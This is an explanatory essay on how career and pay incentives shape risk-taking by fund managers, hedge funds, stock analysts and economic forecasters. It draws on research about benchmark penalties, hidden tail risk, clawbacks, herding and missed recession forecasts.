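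Ellul and colleagues could not observe anyone's pay, so they assigned each job title the average pay for that kind of job. The $752,000 is therefore a demotion converted into dollars. Counting only fixed salaries gives a loss of about $76,000, or 18%. But many of the career histories came from a professional networking site, where people tend to leave out setbacks, so the actual loss may be greater.

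Managers' careers suffered when their funds lagged the benchmark, even if the funds had made money, but there was no significant damage to managers who had lost money and still beaten the benchmark. The penalty for lagging was large when the benchmark had risen and not clearly different from zero when it had fallen. The difference between these two estimates was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a harsher penalty in good times is only suggestive. Ellul and colleagues suggest that employers treat lagging in a boom as a stronger sign of poor skill. If the penalty is harsher in good times, it especially hurts managers who pay for protection against a crash, because that is when they fall behind.

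Ellul and colleagues regard the threat of demotion as useful discipline in an industry where bonuses rise with gains much more than they fall with losses. That is reasonable when a fund lags because its managers are careless or unskilled, but a fund can also lag for two years because it paid for insurance it turned out not to need.

### A hedge against a crash

Suppose a manager who otherwise matches the index can buy a hedge that costs 1.5% of the portfolio a year and pays 40% of the portfolio in a crash. Each year has a 5% chance of a crash, independent of other years. The average payout is therefore 2% a year, and the hedge gains investors 0.5% a year on average. Real hedges are seldom this good a deal, but the manager has reasons to refuse even this one.

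The chance of three years without a crash is 0.95³, or 86%. In that case, the buyer trails the index every year and ends up about 4.4% behind. A company that reviews its managers over three years, the average period, will therefore usually see steady underperformance. Comparing managers with their peers does not help if those peers have not bought the hedge.

The hedge also makes investors much safer. If the index gains 9% in an ordinary year and loses 40% in a crash, the hedged fund gains 7.5% in the ordinary year and loses 1.5% in the crash. Ignoring other fluctuations, the standard deviation of yearly returns falls from 10.7% to 2.0%. But the tracking error, if forecast correctly, rises from zero to 8.7%. A manager with a tracking error limit of 4% could buy less than half of the hedge.

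Chevalier and Ellison's estimates allow a rough calculation of how hedging affects a young manager's risk of termination. Trailing by 1.5 points in a calm year raises the chance of termination by about 2.6 points. Suppose that chance would otherwise be 15.5%, and that a crash makes the hedged manager's job completely safe for the year. Since crashes are rare, this safety lowers the average yearly chance by only 0.8 points, while the calm years raise it by about 2.5. The hedge therefore raises the manager's yearly chance of termination to about 17%, even though it benefits investors.

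This calculation applies estimates from ordinary years to a very unusual one. It also leaves out the fame and new clients that a manager might gain by foreseeing a crash, which could be worth a great deal to someone who still has the job when the crash comes. The manager could also explain the hedge in advance, and an employer who agreed with it could add the 1.5 points back before judging the results. The hedge puts the manager's career at risk when the employer looks only at the gap between the fund's return and the index's.

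### When pay linked to a benchmark works well

A symmetric fee can make the same hedge attractive. Suppose the manager receives a tenth of any gain relative to the index and pays a tenth of any shortfall. The hedge then costs the manager 0.15% of the portfolio in a calm year and earns the manager 3.85% in a crash, for an average gain of 0.05% a year. A manager who can tolerate the risk and does not fear dismissal will buy at least some of it. A fixed bonus for beating the index over three years has the opposite effect. A manager who would finish slightly ahead without the hedge would get the bonus with it only if a crash came during those years, and the chance of that is 14%.

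Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (*Carrot and stick*, 2022) make a more general case for symmetric fees. In their model, managers have private information and may want to take more or less risk than their investors want. Investors can tie fees symmetrically to an appropriate benchmark to move the portfolio toward the risk they want and obtain nearly all the value of the manager's information. The benchmark need not be perfectly efficient, and investors do not have to pay managers extra for bearing the risk of falling behind it.

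The result conflicts with Roll's less than it may appear to. Roll's manager has a target to hit and cares only about tracking error. In the newer model, fees can depend on both absolute and relative performance, so the manager also has a stake in the fund's total return. Evans and colleagues explain that a manager paid for relative performance first copies the benchmark and then adds bets based on private information. Investors who choose the benchmark well therefore give the manager a good starting point.

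Investors who want crash protection could include the hedge in the benchmark, so that a manager who buys it no longer falls behind. But a manager who quietly leaves it out will then beat the benchmark by 1.5 points in every calm year, with the same 86% chance of doing so three years running. Tracking error calculated from those years would be zero, because the gap never varied. To enforce the benchmark, investors would have to inspect the fund's holdings or use a forecast of tracking error that allowed for a crash. The symmetric fee alone might not deter managers, because on a $1 billion fund they would owe $38.5 million after a crash, and few could pay it.

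How tightly to limit deviation from the index depends on the investor's goals. A pension fund may treat its share fund as one part of a larger portfolio and buy crash protection separately. A strict limit on tracking error would then be sensible, because a share manager who also hedged would upset that plan. Whoever runs the whole pension fund decides on crash protection, and their board may compare their results with those of other pension funds. An investor with no other protection needs a limit on total risk as well. Chow (1995), in *Portfolio Selection Based on Return, Risk, and Relative Performance*, suggests that investors who care about both the benchmark and absolute risk should weigh expected return, variance and tracking error together.

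A contract that suits each investor may still be bad for investors as a group. In Kashyap and colleagues' model, benchmarks protect managers from some risk and encourage them to invest, but also lead them to crowd into the same assets. This pushes up prices and lowers returns for everyone, so investors use more benchmarking than is best for society. Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that the size and even the direction of this effect depend on the model, since a similar one that focuses on gathering information implies that investors should use more benchmarking.

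Evidence on symmetric fees is limited, partly because few funds charge them. Ma and colleagues report that American funds with symmetric fees have chosen shares better than other funds, which supports the case for these fees, but have also taken more risk, especially after poor performance. Most managers' own bonuses are not symmetric, so the theoretical defence applies to a contract that relatively few of them have.

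In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2026) studied 1,573 European and offshore funds from 2001 to 2010 whose performance fees rewarded good results without penalizing bad ones. About three quarters of the funds used a risky benchmark, such as a share index. In these funds, stronger immediate rewards led managers to depart further from the benchmark, but the effect almost disappeared when managers had a lot of future fee income to lose. The extra risk had no clear effect on returns. The prospect of future fees thus seems to discourage gambling, but managers who stay close to the benchmark to protect those fees will also be reluctant to buy a hedge that makes them trail it in most years.

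## Hedge funds whose fees reward hidden tail risk

A fund can sell the crash hedge that other fund managers are afraid to buy. At the price used earlier, a seller who otherwise matches the index trails it by 0.5% a year on average. But the seller collects the premium and beats the index in every year without a crash, which looks like skill to an investor who sees only the returns.

Economists call a strategy negatively skewed if it yields small, steady gains and, rarely, a very large loss. *Reputation Concerns and Slow-Moving Capital* (Malliaris and Yan, 2015) repeats the common comparison of such strategies to "picking up nickels in front of a steamroller". Its example is the currency carry trade, in which speculators borrow in a currency with low interest rates and lend in one with high rates. They earn the difference until the high-rate currency suddenly loses value.

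Selling insurance is a good business if the premium is high enough and the investors know what they own. It becomes a problem when investors mistake the premiums for alpha, the return a manager earns beyond fair payment for risk, and pay the manager for talent. This mistake is easy to make with hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds, because many report their gains and losses without revealing how they made them.

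### Rajan at Jackson Hole

At a meeting of central bankers and economists in Jackson Hole in August 2005, Rajan compared the fund managers of the day with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s. Those bankers earned largely fixed salaries, and their depositors could withdraw their money at any sign of incompetence. The bankers had little to gain from risk and a lot to lose, so they were extremely conservative, though Rajan also thought the old system was very inefficient.

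Fund managers' pay is convex in returns, meaning it rises more with gains than it falls with losses. Fees depend on the amount of assets in the fund, and investors put money into a fund that has beaten the market much faster than they take it out of one that has lagged. Hedge fund managers also take a share of the profits, typically 20%, but do not have to pay back a share of the losses.

Because funds report at intervals, the easiest risk to hide is one that rarely produces a loss. Rajan pointed to insurance companies and pension funds that had begun selling guarantees against corporate defaults. He also recalled that in 1994 several American money market funds, which savers regard as riskless, used risky derivatives to raise their returns. After the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly, parent companies had to rescue some of these funds.

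Rajan argued that herding reassures managers who bear such risks, because it limits the damage a collapse would do to their careers. Herding also makes a sudden collapse more likely, because managers who crowd into the same assets push prices away from what the assets are worth. He expected low interest rates to make the problem worse. A manager who keeps 20% of any return above zero earns a decent bonus from safe bonds that pay 6%, but has to look for something riskier when they pay 1%.

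Rajan doubted that investors would write better contracts, partly because a fund's existing investors gain when a run of good results attracts new ones and spreads the costs. Investors also find it hard to punish a manager who followed other managers into heavy losses and can get a job at another fund. In the speech as he gave it, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), Rajan suggested only that top managers invest perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they manage, and leave it there until a year after they quit.

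### The objections, and 2008

Donald Kohn, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in his formal reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), that new financial instruments had spread risk more widely and made banks and other institutions more robust. Lenders had kept lending even as share prices fell and defaults rose sharply between 2001 and 2003. If herding had grown, he would have expected asset prices to become more volatile over time, but he saw no such trend.

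Kohn observed that most asset managers work for firms that plan to be in business for a long time. He expected these firms to set sensible pay without government help, because they have no interest in hiding risks from customers. He also thought that firms would easily evade any pay rules. After Congress taxed some forms of executive pay less favourably in 1993, companies moved to stock options, which many people later blamed for some of the accounting problems of the late 1990s.

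In the record published by the Kansas City Fed (2005), another participant criticized the choice of hedge funds as the main example because their managers already had a great deal of their own wealth at stake. Rajan had partly conceded this, noting that the partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had held substantial stakes in it.

The 2008 financial crisis was evidence against Kohn's view that risk had moved to those best able to bear it. Rajan had warned that banks might stop lending to each other if they suffered losses and nobody knew where the losses were, and this is roughly what happened. He had also answered the point about volatility in advance, noting that tail risk can take a long time to show up and that a shock to credit might do more damage than a fall in share prices.

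*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) cites two pieces of evidence that connect the crisis to pay. The Swiss bank UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that its pay system "did not effectively differentiate" between real alpha and returns from cheap funding. A trader there could borrow cheaply from the bank, buy securities that paid slightly more, and collect a bonus on the difference. Acharya and colleagues argued in 2010 that American banks had manufactured tail risk by deliberately keeping the senior slices of securities backed by poor loans. These slices lose money only in a severe downturn, and rating agencies had rated most of them very safe.

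The crisis supports the critics in one respect, because executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers lost fortunes in their own firms' shares. Their large personal stakes had not made them careful enough. Their losses also suggest that some bankers did not see the danger. Rajan's argument about concealment applies only to bankers who understood the danger and hid it, and the failures of 2008 do not show how many did so and how many missed it.

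### Imitating a skilled manager

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) used an imitation strategy to calculate how much a manager with no skill can earn from hidden tail risk. For example, a manager could stake the whole fund once a year on a bet that has a 10% chance of losing everything and otherwise gains 11.1%. The bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.111 ≈ 1. The fund has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving for five years, and if it does, the manager reports a gain of 11.1% in each of them. Under a contract that pays 2% of the fund and 20% of the gain, the manager earns about 4.2% of the fund a year while it lasts.

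Suppose the fund starts with $100 million, interest rates are zero, and the manager collects the fee at the end of each year that the fund survives. If the fund lasts five years, its investors have about $140 million after fees and no reason to complain. Averaged over all outcomes, however, investors end up with $82 million, and the manager gets the other $18 million. If a hundred managers did this independently, about 59 would go five years without a loss.

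A manager can build such a bet from options. To add 10% to the return on $100 million, the manager sells options that pay out $110 million if the S&P 500, an index of large American shares, is below a chosen level on a chosen day. The manager picks the level at which buyers will pay $10 million for these options. The fund now holds $110 million, which is exactly enough to pay the buyers if the index is below that level. Otherwise, the fund keeps all of it. The price implies a 9.1% chance of ruin. The true chance is slightly lower, because shares on average return more than the safe interest rate on which option prices are based. The trade can take a day, and the fund can hold government bonds for the rest of the year.

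In general, let *x₁*, *x₂* and so on up to *x_T* be one plus the excess return that a skilled manager earns in each of *T* years. An imitator can report exactly the same returns with a probability of at least

*1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)*

and does not need to know how the skilled manager earned them. If the skilled manager beats a 5% safe return by 10% a year for ten years, the imitator's chance of matching the full record is 38.6%. On a $100 million fund, Foster and Young put the imitator's expected fees at more than $40 million, roughly half of what the skilled manager would earn. They add that the imitator need not be a crook. A manager who honestly believes in a strategy that happens to carry a hidden risk of ruin will produce the same record and collect the same fees.

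### Stakes, delays and penalties

Hedge funds often have a high-water mark, which means the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund passes its previous peak. This rule does not stop the imitator, because the imitator's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

Postponing the bonus helps more, but an imitator with no skill can still expect a large payment. In the ten-year example, an imitator who has to wait until the end receives $43.3 million if the fund survives. The 2008 draft of *The Hedge Fund Game* gives this as the expected bonus, but the figure leaves out the chance of a crash. The fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving, so the expected bonus is about $16.7 million. The manager also collects the 2% fee in the meantime.

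A personal stake in the fund, which Rajan proposed, fails because the bet is fair. The manager's own money neither gains nor loses on average, while the fees are pure profit. A stake would deter a manager who dislikes risk, but that manager could offset the risk with private trades or run several funds with independent bets. Only 811 of the 2,364 hedge fund managers in a database that Rajan consulted said they had money in their own funds. Among the 179 who gave an amount, the median stake was 7% of the fund.

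Any penalty large enough to keep out imitators also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. In the ten-year example, an imitator loses the deposit 61.4% of the time and collects the fees 38.6% of the time, so the scheme is worth joining only if the fees for a full record exceed $15.9 million. A skilled manager never forfeits the deposit, but could have invested the $10 million privately and made $15.9 million more than the deposit earns, before counting the safe return. The skilled manager will therefore also stay away unless the fees exceed $15.9 million.

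Foster and Young concluded in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) that no pay contract can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on returns alone. Even if bonuses are delayed or clawed back after later losses, unskilled managers can imitate skilled ones unless investors can also see a manager's positions and strategy.

The proof about penalties assumes that skilled managers could also earn their high returns on the deposit. If their strategy works only at a large scale, or if they can borrow the deposit at a low interest rate, the penalty costs them less than it costs an imitator, so it may work. Imitators must also be willing to risk their careers. In a model in *The economics of hedge funds*, managers with a profitable strategy borrow less after poor results, even if they are indifferent to risk, because closing the fund would end a valuable stream of fees. That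 restraint depends on having a profitable strategy, which imitators lack, so the model gives only limited reason to doubt that they would take the risk.

### Paying for skill without rewarding gambles

Makarov and Plantin took on the easier task of finding a contract that would stop managers from gambling, whether or not it kept out the unskilled ones. In their model, neither the manager nor the investors know at first how skilled the manager is, and both learn from the fund's returns. Investors supply more money as their opinion of the manager improves. The manager can secretly add any gamble that is fair or worse.

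A fair gamble leaves the average return unchanged, so the manager gains from it only if good returns raise future income by more than bad returns reduce it. The incentive is strongest when a skilled manager can earn a lot for each unit of risk, because then a few good returns change investors' opinion of the manager. It is also stronger when the strategy still works with much more money, and when the manager is impatient. Managers who showed early promise and then disappointed are especially likely to gamble. In a simplified version of their model, Makarov and Plantin let managers choose gambles with any pattern of returns. The best choice for the manager was to sell insurance against disasters, with some noise added so that investors could not recognise the trade.

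Their remedy pays the manager on dates that depend on the fund's cumulative performance, so that investors have time to learn whether the skill was real before the manager is paid. The promised amount is always at least what the manager could earn elsewhere, so there is no reason to renegotiate. This is consistent with Foster and Young's result that unskilled managers cannot be kept from applying. Some of the managers hired under the newer contract will still be unskilled, but they will have no reason to pretend to be skilled.

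Investors have to wait longer when the yearly risk of ruin is smaller. A fund with a 10% chance of ruin each year has less than a 10% chance of surviving for 22 years. With a 2% yearly risk, the chance of survival takes 114 years to fall below 10%.

After 2008 regulators adopted simpler versions of the idea. According to the Cato Institute, Bebchuk, Fried and Spamann proposed holding bankers' bonuses in trust so that later losses would reduce the final payment. British rules later required banks to defer important risk-takers' bonuses for three to seven years and keep them subject to clawback for seven to ten. A ten-year clawback would have about a 65% chance of catching a banker who took the 10% gamble every year, but only an 18% chance of catching one who took the 2% gamble.

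*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, models a bank that can redesign the rest of a manager's pay when a regulator requires a delay in payment. In the model, a moderate delay reliably leads the manager to take more care over risk only if the manager has good enough options elsewhere. Otherwise the effect depends on how quickly information about the risks arrives. Long compulsory delays lead the manager to take less care. One plausible reason is that managers value distant pay less, which makes careful work more expensive for the bank, so it pays for less of it.

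Evidence on whether these rules have reduced tail risk is scarce and will probably remain so for some time. Until a disaster comes, a bank whose traders have stopped selling disaster insurance will report much the same results as one whose traders have hidden those sales better. Counting clawbacks would not settle the question either, because a low count could mean that the rule deters gambling or that the gambles have not yet gone wrong.

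### Which managers choose negative skew

Managers can have reason to take tail risk even when they cannot conceal it. In Malliaris and Yan's model, investors learn afterwards which strategy a manager used and take it into account when judging the result, yet many managers still prefer negatively skewed strategies. A manager's reputation is the probability that investors assign to the manager being good. If it falls below that of an average newcomer, investors hire the newcomer instead.

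As an invented example, suppose newcomers have a reputation of 50% and managers can choose among three strategies. The steady strategy succeeds 95% of the time for good managers and 85% for bad ones. The balanced strategy succeeds 60% and 50% of the time, and the long shot 10% and 5%. The table shows a good manager's chance of keeping the job after one year.

| Reputation at the start | Steady | Balanced | Long shot |
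|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

For the manager with a 50% reputation, any failure means dismissal, so the best choice is the steady strategy, which fails least often. In the model, this manager would choose it even if the balanced strategy returned ten percentage points more on average. The manager with a 70% reputation can survive an ordinary failure, but a failure of the steady strategy would cut that reputation to 44%. For the manager with a 40% reputation, success with the steady strategy would raise it only to 43%, so a long shot is the only hope. Malliaris and Yan think most working managers are near the average, because those far below it soon lose their jobs, and that this explains why steady strategies are so popular.

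The same arithmetic makes recovery slow. One failure of the steady strategy cuts a reputation from 50% to 25%, and returning to 50% takes ten successes in a row. Malliaris and Yan use this to explain what happened to funds that traded convertible bonds, which their owners can exchange for shares. These funds managed about $40 billion at the end of 2004, but after large losses their assets fell by half within a few months of 2005. The strategy then seemed more profitable than before, but investors stayed away well into 2006, perhaps because they had lost confidence in the managers who knew how to use it.

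Rajan expected young, unproven managers to take the most tail risk, whereas Di Maggio (2015), in *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps*, finds that star managers exploit their status by exposing investors to it. Part of the difference comes from how investors react to a crash. If they withdraw from every fund, a careful manager gains nothing by having hedged. Some investors did reward the managers who foresaw the 2008 crash, such as John Paulson and Michael Burry. But Di Maggio shows that managers may decline to hedge even when they expect such a reward, because betting on a crash is expensive and damages their reputation until the crash comes.

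### Tail risk in hedge fund returns

If hedge funds sell disaster insurance, their returns should be steady for years and then suddenly terrible. Funds that trade on small price differences between bonds fit this description well. Rajan reports that their worst average monthly loss from 1990 to 1997 was 2.58%. In September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, they lost 6.45%, and in October another 6.09%. An investor who had studied the eight years of results through 1997 would have had no warning of losses that large.

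Malliaris and Yan looked at ten hedge fund indices, each covering a different investment style. Four, representing more than 40% of the assets, had significantly negative skew. Only one, representing less than 1%, had significantly positive skew. These counts may well understate how common negative skew is, because a dangerous strategy can look harmless over a long calm sample.

More direct tests compare funds' returns with those of a known insurance strategy. Agarwal and Naik (2004), cited by Foster and Young, found that the payoffs of many share-trading hedge funds resemble those from selling options that pay out when the S&P 500 falls a long way. Kelly and Jiang concluded in 2012 that a significant part of hedge fund returns can be seen as payment for insuring others against disaster.

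Foster and Young acknowledge that such a resemblance does not prove that managers chose the exposure deliberately. For example, a fund that buys shares in companies involved in takeovers will suffer in a crash because deals fall through, whatever its manager intended. Some investors may also have understood the risk and wanted the premium, but they could have earned a similar one by selling index options themselves, without giving a manager 20% of it.

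## Stock analysts and economists who forecast in public

Stock analysts and economists publish their forecasts, usually under their own names, whereas hedge funds can keep their bets secret. Researchers can therefore compare each forecast with the outcome and with other forecasts made at the time, and then follow the forecaster's career.

### How analysts get promoted

Analysts at brokerage houses forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares to investors. The houses earn commissions when investors trade, and the big ones also earn fees for underwriting (arranging a company's sale of new shares). Houses can earn both more easily when their analysts view a company favorably.

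Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Even at the same accuracy, inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs after forecasts far from the consensus. Younger analysts stayed closer to the consensus than older ones, much as Chevalier and Ellison found among fund managers.

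A master's dissertation by Marcelino (2015), *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, repeated the test on about 18,500 American analysts from 1983 to 2013. It found the same pattern, but weaker, especially after 2003, when regulators reached a settlement with the largest investment firms over conflicts of interest. Marcelino counted analysts as having lost their jobs if their forecasts stopped appearing in I/B/E/S, the main database of such forecasts, so the count presumably includes some who retired or found better work.

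Moves between brokerage houses are easier to interpret. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 houses from 1983 to 2000. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* polls money managers on the best analysts in each industry, and Hong and Kubik counted the ten houses with the most winners as high-status. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, 7.8% of those at high-status houses moved to a lower-status house each year, and 2.7% of those at other houses moved to a high-status one.

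To measure accuracy, Hong and Kubik ranked the analysts who covered each company by the size of their errors and averaged each analyst's ranks over three years. They measured optimism as the share of an analyst's forecasts that were above the average of everyone else's. The table shows how much an extreme score changed the yearly chance of each move. An asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be due to chance.

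| Analyst's past forecasts | Moving down | Moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | +4.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Most accurate tenth | −2.5 points* | +1.1 points |
| Most optimistic tenth, allowing for accuracy | −3.2 points | +2.5 points |
| Least optimistic tenth, allowing for accuracy | +0.4 points* | −0.3 points* |

Accuracy improved an analyst's chance of promotion, but optimism seems to have helped more. Being among the most optimistic tenth nearly doubled that chance. Unusually pessimistic analysts suffered no clear penalty for their pessimism.

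Analysts' careers depended on how accurate they were relative to other analysts. When Hong and Kubik used the absolute size of an analyst's errors instead, large errors had no clear effect on careers. An analyst who misses a company's collapse does not fall behind other analysts if everyone else who covers the company misses it too, and the same is true of fund managers judged against their peers.

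Conflicts of interest reduced the career penalty for inaccuracy and increased the benefit of optimism. The typical analyst's brokerage had recently underwritten about 3% of the companies the analyst covered. When that share was five percentage points higher, being inaccurate raised the risk of demotion by about four points instead of six, and being optimistic lowered it by nearly five points instead of 1.7. The penalty for inaccuracy also shrank during the stock market boom of the late 1990s, from 8.1 points before 1996 to 4.6 afterwards. These estimates are noisy, but they all suggest that analysts had less incentive to be accurate under these conditions.

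Some analysts stay gloomy despite these rewards. Hong and Kubik suggest that some won't, in good conscience, endorse company projections they don't believe. Writing an optimistic report that investors find convincing also takes some skill. Competition seems to reduce bias too. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study of mergers between brokerage houses, which found that forecasts were less biased where more analysts competed.

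### Analysts who exaggerate

Most tests of earnings forecasts find that analysts stray further from the consensus than their evidence warrants. If bold forecasts endanger careers, we would expect the opposite. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share, and an analyst has private evidence that justifies a forecast of $1.10. An analyst who herds might say $1.05, while one who gives the private evidence too much weight might say $1.20. Marinovic and colleagues describe two 2006 studies, one by Chen and Jiang and one by Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, that tested whether forecasts are on average too close to the consensus or too far from it. Both found that they are too far from it.

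The career evidence does not necessarily contradict this. Bold forecasts are risky mainly for inexperienced analysts, and those who survive their early years may be more confident in their own evidence, rightly or wrongly. They may also want the attention they would get for being right when others were wrong.

Recommendations to buy or sell may work differently from earnings forecasts. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007) found in *Do Analysts Herd?* that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. Investors seem to assume that an analyst who moves toward the consensus is partly copying other analysts, and that one who moves away probably has information of their own.

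Beshears and Milkman, in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, found that analysts tend to stand by their view after an out-of-consensus forecast proves wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that analysts return to the consensus as soon as their reputation is at risk. It also makes a lone warning harder to interpret, because an analyst who is still pessimistic after a good quarter may have new evidence or may only be defending the old forecast.

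All these studies use ordinary forecasts and recommendations, most of which have nothing to do with disasters. An analyst who forecasts $1.20 instead of $1.10 is exaggerating, but may not have considered whether the company could go bankrupt.

### 153 recessions

Recessions are a better test of whether forecasters warn about bad outcomes, though they are too common to be true tail outcomes. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared private forecasts of yearly economic growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The private forecasts were the average for each country from Consensus Economics' regular surveys of forecasters, and the IMF forecasts were those it publishes every April and October. The paper defines a recession as a calendar year in which output fell. There were 153 recessions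 in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted by consensus | Recessions predicted by IMF | False alarms by consensus | Average overestimate of growth by consensus in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 81 | 27 | 2.0 points |
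| October of the same year | 118 | 113 | 33 | 0.4 points |

In October of the recession year, the consensus forecast was still for growth in 35 of the 153 cases. All five of the early successes came in the Great Recession of 2008–09 or later. Before that, the consensus had missed all 70 recessions at that early stage. In January 2008 the average forecaster expected the American economy to grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by about 3%.

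Private and official forecasters failed in nearly the same way, and the correlation between their errors was above 0.9. In forecasts made in October of the year before, the private consensus was more accurate than the IMF in 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14 of them.

This similarity is some evidence against commercial pay as the cause of the misses. The IMF's economists don't need to attract clients or trading commissions, yet they predicted recessions no earlier than commercial forecasters did. But they have other reasons to be tactful, because the governments whose economies they forecast are IMF members. The two groups also read each other's forecasts, so if one is too cautious, the other may become so too.

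### What a point forecast leaves out

A forecaster can see a serious risk of recession and still honestly forecast growth. Suppose an economist thinks there is an 80% chance that output will grow by 2.5% next year and a 20% chance that it will fall by 2%. The most likely outcome is growth of 2.5%, and the average, weighted by probability, is growth of 1.6%. Either is a reasonable answer to a request for a single number, and neither predicts a recession. With these growth rates, the average drops below zero only when the chance of recession exceeds about 56%.

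If the principal penalizes the square of the error, the forecaster should report the average, but if the penalty is the size of the error, the forecaster should report the median, which is 2.5% in this example. The average at least changes when the risk changes. But a reader who sees a forecast of 1.6% can't tell whether the economist expects a sluggish year or a good year with some risk of a bad one.

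A forecaster could be very good at judging the risk of recession and still never predict one. For example, a forecaster might correctly identify 18% of years as dangerous, with a 30% chance of recession, and the rest as fairly safe, with an 8% chance. Recessions would then happen in about 12% of years, as they did in the 63 countries, and about 45% of them would come in the years marked as dangerous. These warnings would be valuable to a government or a bank, but the forecaster's point forecasts would show growth every year and would predict none of the 153 recessions.

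Averaging many forecasts hides even more. Suppose every economist expects growth of 3% and also has a private clue about the true figure. Marinovic and colleagues estimated from American data that the best weight for an economist to put on such a clue was about 13%. If growth is going to be −2%, and the errors in the clues cancel out over a large group, the economists' honest forecasts will average 3 − 0.13 × 5, or about 2.4%. Somebody who could see all the clues would know that a recession was coming. In reality, economists share many errors, so pooling their clues would work much less well, but the average forecast would still be too close to the original expectation.

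Judging forecasters only by recession years also makes them seem worse than they are. Honest average forecasts vary less than outcomes do, so they will generally be too high in the worst years and too low in the best ones. An and colleagues found that in boom years the consensus was still about 1.5 points too low in December. They took this as partial support for the view that forecasters lack information, since a fear of predicting recessions would not explain why they also miss booms. But an error that large is harder to excuse in December, when so much of the year's data is available.

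The false alarms also give a rough test of whether fear keeps forecasters from predicting recessions. If economists predicted a recession only when they were almost certain, nearly all their predictions should come true. In April of the year before, the consensus predicted 13 recessions, of which only five happened. By October it had predicted 32, of which 14 happened. As a group, economists don't seem to wait for overwhelming evidence, but the numbers are small, and an average forecast can hide a good deal of caution by individuals.

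Surveys that ask for probabilities avoid some of these problems. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63% on average, and none came. Their forecast may still have been sound, since events given a 63% chance should fail to happen more than a third of the time. The survey suggests that economists are willing to warn of a recession in public when many of their peers are doing the same. The previous American recession, in 2020, by contrast, followed a pandemic that no economist forecasting in April 2019 could reasonably have foreseen.

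### Slow updating

Economists also change their forecasts too gradually. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus argued that people break good or bad news to themselves slowly. If forecasters used all their information at once, nobody could predict the next revision from the last one. An and colleagues tested this by comparing revisions made between October and April with those made over the following six months. When the consensus forecast for a country moved by one point in the first period, it moved on average another 0.35 points in the same direction in the second. IMF forecasts moved another 0.21 points.

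Slow updating can explain only a small part of the missed recessions. Between April and October of the year before a recession, the consensus forecast fell by about one point on average. If each revision is followed by another about a third as large, making all of them at once would have cut the forecast by roughly 1.6 points. The consensus would still have overestimated growth by more than four points. During recession years, An and colleagues found no clear sign of slow updating, and forecasters cut their forecasts much faster than usual.

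A lack of information probably explains more of the failure to predict recessions. Official data arrive late, and many economic models assume that growth soon returns to normal. Some recessions follow shocks that are hard to predict, such as currency crises, but An and colleagues found that forecasters did about as badly on recessions that did not follow a currency or debt crisis. An and colleagues did not claim to know why forecasters failed, and said that poor information, weak incentives and slow updating could each be part of the explanation.

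### Do economists shade their forecasts?

Economists may lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they would gain by rightly predicting one, which would give them a reason to stay close to the consensus. However, most studies of economists who forecast under their own names find that they stray too far from it.

Marinovic and colleagues studied the annual forecasts of American growth that *Business Week* published from 1972 to 2004. They estimated that the economists put a weight of about 27% on their private evidence, twice the 13% that would have been best. They found almost no sign that the economists wanted to stay close to the consensus. But they acknowledged that simple overconfidence would produce the same result.

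Economists can gain from exaggeration, because an extreme forecast attracts attention if it turns out to be right, although it will probably be less accurate. Laster, Bennett and Geoum built a model in 1999 in which employers value accuracy because it helps the firm's reputation, and publicity because it brings in new customers. In 2002 Owen Lamont found that older and better-established forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. This fits the evidence from analysts and fund managers, since people with secure reputations have less to lose from being wrong alone.

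Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found similar behaviour in forecasts of how many homes builders would start. Deliberately or not, forecasters scattered their predictions around the consensus, and in Canada and the United States more scattering went with lower accuracy. In most such studies, researchers have to guess what forecasters knew about the consensus, but participants in an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts were told what it was. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* reports that their forecasts also moved away from it.

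But the usual tests can easily mislead, because random quirks in forecasts can look like both herding and exaggeration, as Clements (2018) showed in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* Suppose a flaw in an economist's model makes one quarter's forecast half a point too high. The forecast is above the consensus and overshoots the actual figure, so a test based on errors will count it as exaggeration. When the flaw disappears, the next forecast falls back toward the consensus, which looks like herding in a test based on revisions. Clements applied both kinds of test to the inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. One suggested that about 60% of the forecasters herded, and the other that around half exaggerated. Clements concluded that the evidence for either was "far from compelling".

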